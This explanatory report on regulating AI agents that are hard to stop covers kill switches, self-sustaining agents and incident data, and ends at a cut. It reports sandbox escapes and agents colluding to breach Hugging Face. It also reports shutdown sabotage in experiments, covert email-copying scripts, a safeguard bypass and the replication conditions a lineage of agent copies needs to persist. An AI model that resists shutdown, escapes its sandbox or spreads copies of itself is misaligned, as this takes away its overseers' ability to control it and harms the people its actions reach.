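# Regulatory planning for AI systems that cannot practically be switched off

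## What makes an AI system impractical to switch off?

For regulatory purposes, an AI system is hard to stop if no single actor can halt it quickly, lawfully and without unacceptable consequences. This depends not only on the software but also on who runs the system, who relies on it and who has the right to interfere. The definition is broader than "loss of control", which the United Nations' scientific panel on AI described in September 2026 as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. An AI system may do exactly what its owner wants and still be hard to stop because thousands of businesses rely on it.

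Most of the present concern is about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps and act through tools or accounts with limited human involvement. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) explains that a chatbot that invents a fact misinforms its user, while an agent may act on the invented fact and delete the wrong file. Members of the US Congress have responded to this concern with bills on an AI "kill switch". Whether a switch is the right image depends on how an agent works.

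### The parts of an agent

Engineers often describe an agent as a model plus a harness, as *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) does. The model is the trained network, stored as a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of that file can run it. The harness, or agent program, is ordinary software that calls the model, holds its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that open accounts) and carries out its requests. The two often run on computers owned by different companies. The developer that trained the model may have no connection with the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its task and permissions.

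Suppose an operator wants an agent to answer a supplier's email. The agent program sends the model the supplier's message, the task and a description of the available tools. The model returns text that amounts to a request to send a certain reply to a certain address. The model never accesses the mail account itself. The program checks the request against its permissions, logs in to the account with the stored password and sends the message. It then passes the result back to the model as new text, and the cycle repeats until the task is done.

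An agent program usually runs under two kinds of restrictions. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what the program can reach, and permissions determine which actions inside it need someone's approval. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the two fail independently, so a careful list of permissions does not protect against a flaw in the sandbox.

An AI agent can be stopped at several points, but a stop at any one of them may leave something running. Typing an instruction to stop only gives the model more text to process. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* therefore recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation checks that agents told to stop, including those working as a team, have lost their access and ceased activity. Cutting off the model goes further, but the agent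 program can call a different one. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that if his connection to OpenAI failed he could switch to Anthropic, then to a model on a private cloud, and as a last resort to a Chinese model. Revoking a password closes only one account, so an agent can keep using any others it has access to.

OpenAI's emergency stop also treats the model separately from the program that calls it. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research task in which a model produces output. Each task has an identifying number, and the software that runs the model checks with the service that the number is still authorised before generating anything. Once someone stops a task, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the research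 process calling the model may carry on, but it gets no more answers. That is probably enough inside one company's infrastructure, where the process has no other model to call. An agent program on the open internet with accounts at three model providers could switch to another provider if one cut it off.

### Five reasons a stop may be impractical

An AI system can be impractical to switch off because copies of it may be running in many places. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep apart. They found a way to exchange messages and reached the open internet, and some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, as Perez recounts. A victim of such an attack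 can defend its own machines but cannot reach the processes attacking them. Part of the technical difficulty is that nobody can halt every copy without first knowing where the copies are.

Releasing a model's weights makes the same problem harder. A developer that offers its model only as an online service can close the service. Once it has published the weights, it has no connection to the copies that others have downloaded and cannot send them a command to shut down. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Its definition covered the training run, the model itself and those derivatives that the developer controls, but not copies held by others. After release the obstacle is technical, but it results from a business decision that a law could have governed. So far the law has not regulated the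 distribution channel either. None of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed is addressed to the hubs from which people download models.

Sometimes a system can be switched off, but nobody has the authority to do it. Perez imagines an agent that controls a connected oven and lets it overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. The child is best placed to act but has no permissions. In commercial systems the gap is less visible, because the developer, the operator and the hosting company can each halt part of the system, but none has the right to halt all of it. Authority can also be too easy to claim. In one documented case an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Better engineering only partly fixes these legal and institutional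 faults, because someone must decide whose orders count before a system can usefully verify who is giving them.

Even when a system can lawfully be stopped, so many people may depend on it that no one will accept the losses from stopping it. This economic obstacle grows as more people come to rely on the system. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and global service resumed only on 1 July. According to Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, the main reaction abroad was alarm at an American "kill switch" over deployed models, which strengthened the case for national AI projects. Private companies face a similar problem on a smaller scale. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation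 RAND told USA Today that shutting off a data centre halts everything in it, which exposes the company to liability and angry customers. He argued that it may never be rational for the people in charge to act if they are not liable for failing to do so.

The remaining reason, which gets the most attention, is that the system may act to prevent its own shutdown. Theorists have long expected this of goal-directed systems, since almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running. Schlatter and colleagues, whose experiments Perez reviews, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and found that some sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, in up to 97% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown did not prevent this, and most models resisted more often when the researchers moved that instruction into the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank a user's requests.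 The tests put 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, in stylised dilemmas, and they show that resistance is possible but not how common it is. In a separate benchmark of ordinary, harmless scenarios, resisting shutdown was among the rarest kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. Resistance is a technical problem, but a model's command to disable its own shutdown has no effect unless the agent program has the necessary permissions and executes it.

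These reasons can occur together, and a remedy for one does little about the others. For example, a law that lets a minister order a shutdown provides the missing authority, but it does not remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

### Stopping a system and undoing an action

Being unable to stop a system is a different problem from being unable to reverse its actions. An operator may be able to halt a payment agent in a second by revoking its access to the bank account, but this does not recover payments already made. Perez gives the example of an agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. The owner can stop the agent, but unwinding completed trades is slow, costly and incomplete. Conversely, nobody can recall a freely downloadable model that summarises documents, but most of what it does can be corrected or ignored.

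The term "irreversible deployment" covers any release or use of an AI system that no one can later withdraw, or whose effects no one can undo. A regulator has to consider these two cases separately because they call for action at different times. An hour's delay in stopping a system is a nuisance if its effects can be undone, but even 35 seconds may be too long for an agent that makes irreversible trades or payments. In that case, the useful controls are those that apply before the agent acts.

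Switching off an AI agent does not undo what it has already done. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026, one of its agents wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, Hindustan Times reported. Had the scripts run, halting the agent afterwards would not have recalled the copied messages. A halted agent may also have scheduled tasks or sent instructions that other systems go on carrying out. Some machinery reaches a safe state, in which it can be left stopped without causing further harm, only if someone shuts it down in the right order.

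### Four questions for any stop

Perez objects to the term "kill switch" because it treats stopping a machine as a mechanical matter and as a single act, whereas he regards stopping as an institutional practice. His best evidence is an escalator accident. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a Boston-area station and was caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes, riders went past a marked, working stop button that any of them was entitled to press. The man died ten days later.

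Perez replaces the idea of a switch with four questions. He asks what can technically be interrupted, at which point, how fast and with what side effects (his term is "technical affordances"); who may order the interruption, and over whose objection ("interruption authority"); what evidence is enough to justify it ("epistemic triggers"); and whose knowledge counts in raising the alarm and in contesting it ("epistemic standing"). The answers are all disputed for AI agents, but they are easy for an escalator, where the button stops the steps, anyone may press it, the danger is in plain view and no expertise is needed.

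The June order against Anthropic shows that much can remain in dispute even when a company plainly can cut off access to its models. The government justified the order by citing a demonstrated method of getting around the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. The parties disagreed about the evidence and, most of all in Perez's reading, about who should have the final say on whether the model was safe.

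In a similar but smaller incident at OpenAI in September 2026, a model in training got around its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, and OpenAI described confusion over whether anyone should have stopped it. The delay began with the failure of the automatic stop, and doubt about what the alert required seems to have prolonged it.

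Control Room fixes the shutdown mechanism, but it does not settle who should give the order or on what grounds, and its 35 seconds begin only when the order arrives. Under a separate OpenAI rule, the responsible teams are expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a monitoring alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which is unusual but sensible where a pause does little harm. Commercial products face the same problem. The security company CrowdStrike now sells an "AI Kill Switch" that terminates an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts off its access to the customer's network. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, said that knowing in time which agent to stop is harder than stopping it.

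### Is anything really beyond switching off?

There is a good case that "cannot be switched off" is the wrong description because it obscures people's responsibility. Today's agents run on ordinary software, on computers that someone owns, through accounts that someone opened. Perez, despite his doubts about the kill switch, notes that revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection will stop an agent program whatever the model produces. Vermeer says that at the scale of one building, stopping a system could be as easy as pulling a plug. On this view, each of the five obstacles results from a decision. Somebody published the weights, granted broad permissions, built a service that could not separate one group of users from another, or left the question of authority open.

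Nguyen takes nearly the opposite position. He says a harness can be as short as 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet, often across several computers, so the only guaranteed kill switch is to shut down the whole internet. He may be right about what can be guaranteed, but the claim is too strong for ordinary cases, because the harness still needs a host, a model to call and usually a paid account, each provided by a company that can withdraw it.

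The argument from human choice holds best for an agent with a known operator and a few suppliers, as most agents in commercial use have. It is weaker when the choice has already been made, since knowing that somebody decided to publish a set of weights doesn't help a regulator who wants to withdraw them. It would also be weaker if no one were left to choose, as with a self-sustaining agent, which earns enough to pay for its own computing and can continue without its operator. A think-tank paper covered in Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) treats agents that never stop as the next big AI risk. Even a self-sustaining agent would run on computers rented from some company, though the company might not know it was renting to an agent.

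## How close are today's AI agents to running without an operator?

No published evidence yet shows an AI agent supporting itself for long without a person behind it, though agents can now do a good deal of paid work and, in tests, many of the steps needed to copy themselves. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue that "self-sovereign agents" are a near-term possibility. They use the term for agents that can sustain themselves, copy or move themselves between computers, and change their methods when conditions change. They give no date for "near-term", so the claim is best tested one ability at a time.

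### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues divide the path to such a system into four levels. At Level 1, the agent is a sponsored tool. It can browse the web, write code and carry out long tasks, but a person or company supplies its accounts, computing power and means of payment. They call termination at this level trivial, since the sponsor can shut down the process or revoke the credentials. This is too optimistic, because someone must first identify the sponsor. OpenAI took days to recognise that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were its own.

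An agent reaches Level 2 when it can hold and spend money and its expected income covers its costs. Its sponsor can then no longer stop it by withdrawing funds. But it still runs on a particular host's machines or through an account tied to somebody's identity, so shutting down that one instance disables it, however much money it holds. In practice, the power to stop it has passed from the operator to the hosting company.

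A Level 3 agent can start new instances of itself on other computers and pass on its keys, policies and memory. Qu and colleagues call the result a "lineage", which does not depend on any single machine. Stopping it means halting most of the copies at about the same time, or halting something they all depend on. As Qu and colleagues describe it, the agent copies its own program and buys the model's output as a running cost. If every copy buys from the same model provider, that provider could still stop them all, as long as it can recognise them.

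At Level 4 the agent also revises its own strategy, tools and code, tests the changes and reverses any that make it perform worse. If a platform closes off one source of income, the agent can look for another. Qu and colleagues call this "launch-and-detach", because the system no longer depends on what its developer wants or on any one organisation. Stopping it would probably require several companies to act together, and to keep acting as the agent changed. Qu and colleagues still assume that the agent keeps the overall goal its developer gave it, such as earning steady revenue, so a human still makes the initial decision.

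The levels measure independence, and the number of parties that have to cooperate to halt an agent changes from one level to the next. They don't measure danger. A Level 1 agent with access to a hospital's systems could do far more damage than a Level 3 agent that sells logos.

### Two conditions that a regulator can influence

Qu and colleagues attach a condition to Level 2 and another to Level 3. The first is that the agent breaks even:

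E[R] ≥ C(model) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over a period such as a week. The terms on the right are its costs over the same period: running the model, paying for outside tools, renting computers and storage, transaction fees, and money wasted on failed attempts. A regulator can try to reduce the revenue or raise the costs. The paper suggests "economic frictions" for fully automated participation in markets, checks that a human is present in sensitive settings, and monitoring for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing.

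Frictions that reduce an agent's earnings work slowly, because an agent that loses money can keep running until its savings run out. With $5,000 saved and a loss of $100 a week, it would last almost a year. Frictions may also push the agent toward illicit work. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking revenue may discover that such work pays better than lawful work. A rule that reduced only lawful earnings would strengthen that incentive. Frictions also affect ordinary commercial agents, so it would make more sense to impose them on agents that have no accountable operator than to tax automation in general.

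Under the second condition, a lineage persists if new copies appear faster than anyone removes them, or λ(spawn) > λ(takedown). Suppose a hypothetical lineage has 100 running copies, and each week it adds new copies equal to 20% of the number at the start of the week. If hosting companies remove 30% of that starting number each week, the total shrinks by 10% a week, leaving about 35 copies after ten weeks (100 × 0.9¹⁰). If they remove only 10%, the total grows by 10% a week and reaches about 260 copies after ten weeks (100 × 1.1¹⁰).

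Preventing new copies can be as effective as removing old ones. If removal stays at 10% a week but no new copies can start, the number again falls to about 35 in ten weeks. A single large sweep may have only a temporary effect. If the companies delete 90 of the 100 copies in a day, then return to removing 10% a week while the survivors keep adding 20%, the lineage is back to about 100 copies in 24 weeks. Even a shrinking lineage takes time to disappear. At a net decline of 10% a week, 100 copies take 44 weeks to fall below one.

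Real rates would change over time, and a regulator would rarely know how many copies existed at the start. Removal might also be faster than the example suggests, because copies that share a host could disappear together. The two conditions are connected because starting a new copy costs money, so anything that cuts an agent's surplus also slows its copying.

### What agents can earn

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues conceded that there was only weak evidence that AI agents can earn money. They cited a score of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether agents can complete real freelance projects. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the test uses 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, and the projects took a human 29 hours on average. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which a reasonable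 client would accept the agent's version.

That score was the best when the index appeared in October 2025, but it is now well out of date. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report, gives the leaderboard scores of 10 November 2026 as 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It adds that the Center for AI Safety sees the score doubling every three months. A percentage cannot keep doubling for long, and the best model still failed on 58.7% of the projects.

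An agent with such a score could support itself only if it earned enough to cover its costs. In the July tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose output is more expensive. Freelancers had earned an average of about $633 per project. An agent that charged that price and was paid only for work a client would accept would earn about $100 per attempt at July's success rate and about $261 at November's. If it spent $150 on each attempt, it would have lost money in July and made a profit in November.

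This calculation is rough and probably overstates the agent's earnings. A few expensive projects raise the average, and the median project paid only $200. At that price, the agent would take in $83 per attempt even at November's rate, and would lose money if it spent the full $150. The calculation also assumes that Fable 5.2 costs as much to run as Fable 5 and that success does not depend on price. But agents do best at tasks such as sound effects, logos and report writing, which may well be the cheaper ones.

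The index also leaves out much of what a freelancer does to get paid. Scale AI excluded projects that involve direct contact with the client, and the agent receives the brief and all the files at the start. It does not have to find the customer, agree a price or deal with a complaint. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, February 2026) argues that high scores on the index and two similar tests would not imply that AI could automate a profession from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

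Brand and Burnham work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that has since tested the models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models on real Epoch tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2, which leads the Remote Labor Index. An agent below that standard can still sell something, but it usually needs somebody to catch its mistakes.

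An agent without an operator would have to catch its own errors, which is a particular weakness of today's agents. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own output. An automated judge that it built to replace its human evaluators accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted about 6%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain in any usable form. A paying client would eventually discover this, and the agent would earn less.

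There is little direct evidence of agents making money. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's claim on LinkedIn that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a company that puts the cost of running its model at roughly a dollar an hour in some configurations, or about $168 for a full week. The two figures come from different systems, but together they suggest a business that barely breaks even, before counting the developer's setup time.

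### What the replication tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute had seen no evidence of a model attempting to replicate spontaneously. It also judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", as Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources.

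The AI Security Institute's tests cover simplified versions of replication, so the 60% is not the chance that a model could escape and spread. The institute's benchmark, *RepliBench*, breaks replication down into obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out of a secured system, installing them on new computers and staying there for a long time. Its 86 tasks use simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible. The institute says that a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but a model that can do them all might still fail to put them together.

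The first five models tested on *RepliBench* could rent computers from a cloud company and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They had trouble passing "know your customer" checks, which companies use to verify a client's identity, and setting up copies that kept running. Both weaknesses make it easier for removal to keep pace with copying, because an agent that cannot pass an identity check starts fewer copies, and one that cannot maintain its copies loses some without anyone taking them down. Identity checks at hosting companies therefore look like a useful barrier, although these results are from older models.

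The tests also set a harder task than Qu and colleagues' Level 3 requires. Copying an agent program that buys its model output from a provider doesn't require the break-in or the powerful computers needed to steal and run a leading model's weights. Good security around a developer's weights would therefore do little to stop a lineage of such programs, though the provider could still cut it off.

Newer evidence suggests greater ability, but much of it is hard to weigh. The institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, and models have improved considerably since. According to the blog Live in the Future, the research group Palisade found in 2026 that models instructed to hack and copy themselves could do so on weakly protected targets, and it described this result as an upper bound. *Anthropic Warns AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate 2026* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that in October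 2026 Anthropic warned that models were getting close to being able to copy themselves onto new hardware and keep running without a person. A developer's warning deserves attention, but this one is a forecast, and none of this evidence is a documented case of an agent copying itself and surviving on the open internet.

### Truth Terminal and Spore.fun

Two existing projects come closest to running without an operator, and Qu and colleagues count both as partial examples. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that manages a social media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Spore.fun lets agents "evolve, reproduce, and compete" in a shared environment. According to Qu and colleagues, then, software has posted in public, controlled money and produced successors without continuous human oversight.

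Truth Terminal and Spore.fun both fall well short of running without an operator. Qu and colleagues do not separate what the software did in either project from what its creators and followers did. Spore.fun's agents reproduced in an environment designed for the purpose, which is little evidence of whether they could do so among hosting companies that wanted to remove them. Most projects of this type also have a single source of income, typically issuing meme coins, which are cryptocurrencies whose value rests largely on jokes and online attention. Qu and colleagues accept that this makes the projects vulnerable to a change in one platform's policy. On their scale, Truth Terminal partly reaches Level 2, and Spore.fun reaches an artificial version of Level 3.

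Truth Terminal exposes a gap in the break-even condition, because an agent that already has enough money does not need to be good at freelance work. Qu and colleagues cite a BBC article whose headline describes Truth Terminal as a "crypto millionaire". If its coins could be sold for a million dollars, that would keep an agent running for more than a century at a dollar an hour. For a regulator, a large gift or a lucky speculation could matter more than steady earnings, and a benchmark of paid work would not detect either.

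It is unclear how common this might become. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), an August survey of work combining AI and crypto, concludes that the combination is still at a very early stage. It lists "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the possible dangers, but says researchers have yet to work out which of these threats are realistic.

### Would such agents be unprofitable, or blocked?

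Qu and colleagues reply to several objections, including the claim that agents could not earn enough to survive. They accept this claim for the near term, which is in some tension with their main thesis. But they argue that an agent could support itself with one narrow kind of work or with occasional profitable periods, and they expect the range of such work to widen as models become cheaper. The rise in the Remote Labor Index since April supports their argument, especially because the successes are concentrated in a few kinds of work.

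But the authors leave out competition. If one agent can make a profit from logos, so can thousands of others, including agents whose operators find clients and correct mistakes. Elsewhere the authors predict that agents will push down the price of standardised digital work, which would also reduce the agents' own income. A self-funding agent would have to keep finding work that had not yet become cheap, which requires the Level 4 ability to adapt. The authors describe reliable self-modification as an unsolved problem, since attempts at it can damage the agent's existing abilities.

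Another objection is that cloud companies, platforms and governments would block these agents. Qu and colleagues answer that an agent can spread across providers and countries and hold money outside banks, so central control "affects prevalence, not existence". This is their weakest reply, because it conflicts with their own second condition. If companies remove copies faster than new ones appear, the lineage eventually dies out, so strong enough control does affect existence. They are right that some hosts may not cooperate, and that even a few agents could do disproportionate harm, as early malware did. But a regulator that made such agents rare and short-lived would still have achieved most of what regulation usually achieves.

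Developers probably would not want to give up control completely, either. Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding agents to send at least part of their income to the developer, since a fully independent agent earns its creator nothing. If so, the first such agents will usually have a beneficiary whom an investigator could look for. The exceptions would be agents released as experiments, out of conviction, or with malicious aims. Qu and colleagues reasonably doubt that legal risk would deter everyone who might release an agent for these reasons.

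"Near-term" is a fair description of Level 2 in some narrow line of work, and a lucky investment could get an agent there sooner. The evidence for Level 3 comes from tests of component skills, not from the open internet. The argument for Level 4 is mainly that the necessary parts exist, and the paper's account of long-term reliability gives good reason to doubt that they work together yet. Regulators probably have some time, but the jump from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is a reason not to count on much.

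### A stop that does not need the agent's consent

Models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, but nobody knows how often they would do so in real use. Regulators can decide how a stop should work without knowing this. Developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), and the institute's tests indicate that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. A stop should therefore not depend on the agent's cooperation. An operator may reasonably start by telling an agent to finish its current step and close down, which can avoid leaving work half done, but someone must be able to force it to stop if it continues.

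## When AI systems have caused harm, who stopped them?

In most recorded cases, nobody stopped the system. The fullest evidence comes from Perez's study of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI systems. He used the database as it stood in May 2026, set aside 80 incidents for developing his method, and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. The models classified each incident by whether an AI system was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez resolved their disagreements under rules he had fixed beforehand and dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental. He found no stop in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or 80%.

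An event counts as a stop only if it interrupts the system. Apologies, later patches and lawsuits do not qualify, nor does withdrawing a system once the harm is complete. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and continued its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez does not count this as a stop. His exact criterion is unclear, because he does count Uber's decision in 2018 to suspend its self-driving tests after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. A broader definition would lower the 80%. However, Perez counted doubtful cases as stops, and he calculates that not counting them would raise the figure to about 86%.

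The database includes only incidents that somebody reports, so 80% is not the share of all harmful AI systems that keep running unchecked. When someone quietly stops a system before it causes harm, there is little to report. The database accepts near-harms but doesn't label them consistently, so Perez cannot say how many it contains.

### Who did the stopping

Private organisations chose to stop the system in 76 of the 241 cases. For example, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages. Government agencies and executives ordered 58 stops, and courts ordered 41. Platforms and cloud providers cut off the system in 34 cases. The nearest thing in the data to a kill switch, a technical cutoff inside the system that worked while the harm was happening, accounted for only 32 stops, or 13%.

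Perez concludes that institutions stop harmful AI far more often than switches do. That is true of his records, but they include few prevented harms, which probably affects the count for built-in cutoffs most. If a cutoff works within a second, there may be no victim and no report, whereas a court order is usually a public document about a harm that has gone on for some time. His ranking is therefore better evidence of what happens when built-in controls have failed or were never installed than of how well they work.

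In the agency cases that Perez describes, the regulator already controlled permission to operate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Pony.ai's driverless-testing permit in 2021. In 2019, acting on preliminary evidence, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. An agent that designs logos or answers email has no such permit to suspend. Courts acted against a wider range of systems, and 28 of the 41 orders rested on public law, such as constitutional and human-rights law. In 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. The other 13 orders rested on private claims. One was a 2020 Italian ruling that Deliveroo's algorithm for ranking its riders was discriminatory and had to change.

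### Why nobody stopped the rest

Perez found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, somebody could have used an existing stop but did not. In another 506, the technology to stop the system existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional power to use it or to make others use it. His example is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. US courts went on using it for years after researchers had documented its errors and racial skew, because no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it. In the remaining 126 cases, somebody would first have had to build the technology. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer because its cameras did not distinguish the trailer from a bright sky, and no system then existed that could have detected the danger in time.

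The missing element depended heavily on the type of harm. It was authority in 92% of the economic harms, 90% of the societal ones and 83% of the informational ones, but in only 20% of the physical ones. This difference is partly to be expected, because a court can order a platform to remove a false image weeks after it appeared, whereas a car about to hit a trailer needs a mechanism that can brake in time.

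The degree of autonomy matters too. Perez gives the rate of stops for each group and the number of cases in which authority or technology was missing. The other counts in this table are calculated from those figures.

| Type of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available, not used | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
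| Agentic | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

In the agentic cases Perez reviewed, it was more common for a stop to be available but unused (47 cases) than for a stop to be missing (35 cases). Perez concludes that agentic systems usually lack the technical capacity to be stopped, which is correct for the 35 cases but not for the 47. Some of the 47 may be misclassified, because Perez put certain doubtful cases in that column by rule. Even so, the table gives regulators a reason to ask who is supposed to use a stop, as well as whether one exists.

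People stopped 32% of the agentic systems and 18% of the non-agentic ones. It is unclear from the data whether people are warier of autonomous machines or such machines are more dangerous. The data also provide little evidence about software agents, because Perez counts self-driving cars and patrol robots as agentic, and software agents make up only six of the 30 agentic cases in which technology was missing. Systems resisted being stopped in only two of the 1,213 incidents. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political fixation into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

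The finding about missing authority is less secure than the 80% figure. Claude and Codex agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Their agreement on feasibility scores 0.32 on a standard measure that corrects for chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models may also have been wrong where they agreed. Perez rechecked 24 such cases, chosen mostly because they were hard or important, and changed five.

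The legal share also depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez instructed both models to treat harms from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as cases of missing legal authority. He reasons that these cases mainly lack a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. If all 249 counted as missing technology instead, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. That is an extreme assumption, and Perez's milder test, which reverses only the 78 cases that he settled by the rule, gives 68%. The contrast with physical harms remains in both tests, because few physical harms involve deepfakes and most already count as technical.

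### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two stops in the summer of 2026 happened too late to be included in Perez's data. One was the June order against Anthropic, which cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released on 9 June. The two were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went to the public behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests, while Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report and issued the order in response.

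The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. An Axios headline that Perez cites put the deadline at 90 minutes. But Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, had a script send Fable 5 a message about once a minute, and the first failure came at 9:59 pm, more than four and a half hours after the order arrived. Even with that delay, Anthropic, which offered its models only as a service, had withdrawn them worldwide in an evening. A law-firm article on Mondaq points out that customers abroad had no warning.

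Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over one narrow bypass set a standard that would halt nearly all new releases by the leading developers. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. In later tests, every model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order removed very little of the capability that worried the government, because the other models stayed available.

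The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier. By Anthropic's figures, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful future models and quick notice of serious bypasses. Bove (2026) described the result as a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

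The weak point of this stop was its legal authority. Export controls restrict what foreigners may receive, but an American could have used the same bypass, so the order was a poor match for the supposed danger. It affected Americans only because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality. Perez notes that the directive remains unpublished and its legal basis unstated, so outsiders cannot tell what Anthropic had to prove to get its models back. He still sees merit in how they returned, because a repair and a test came before the reopening, and most laws on stopping AI barely cover how to restart it. But the parties seem to have improvised this sequence, and nothing obliges a government to follow it next time.

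### The intrusion at Hugging Face

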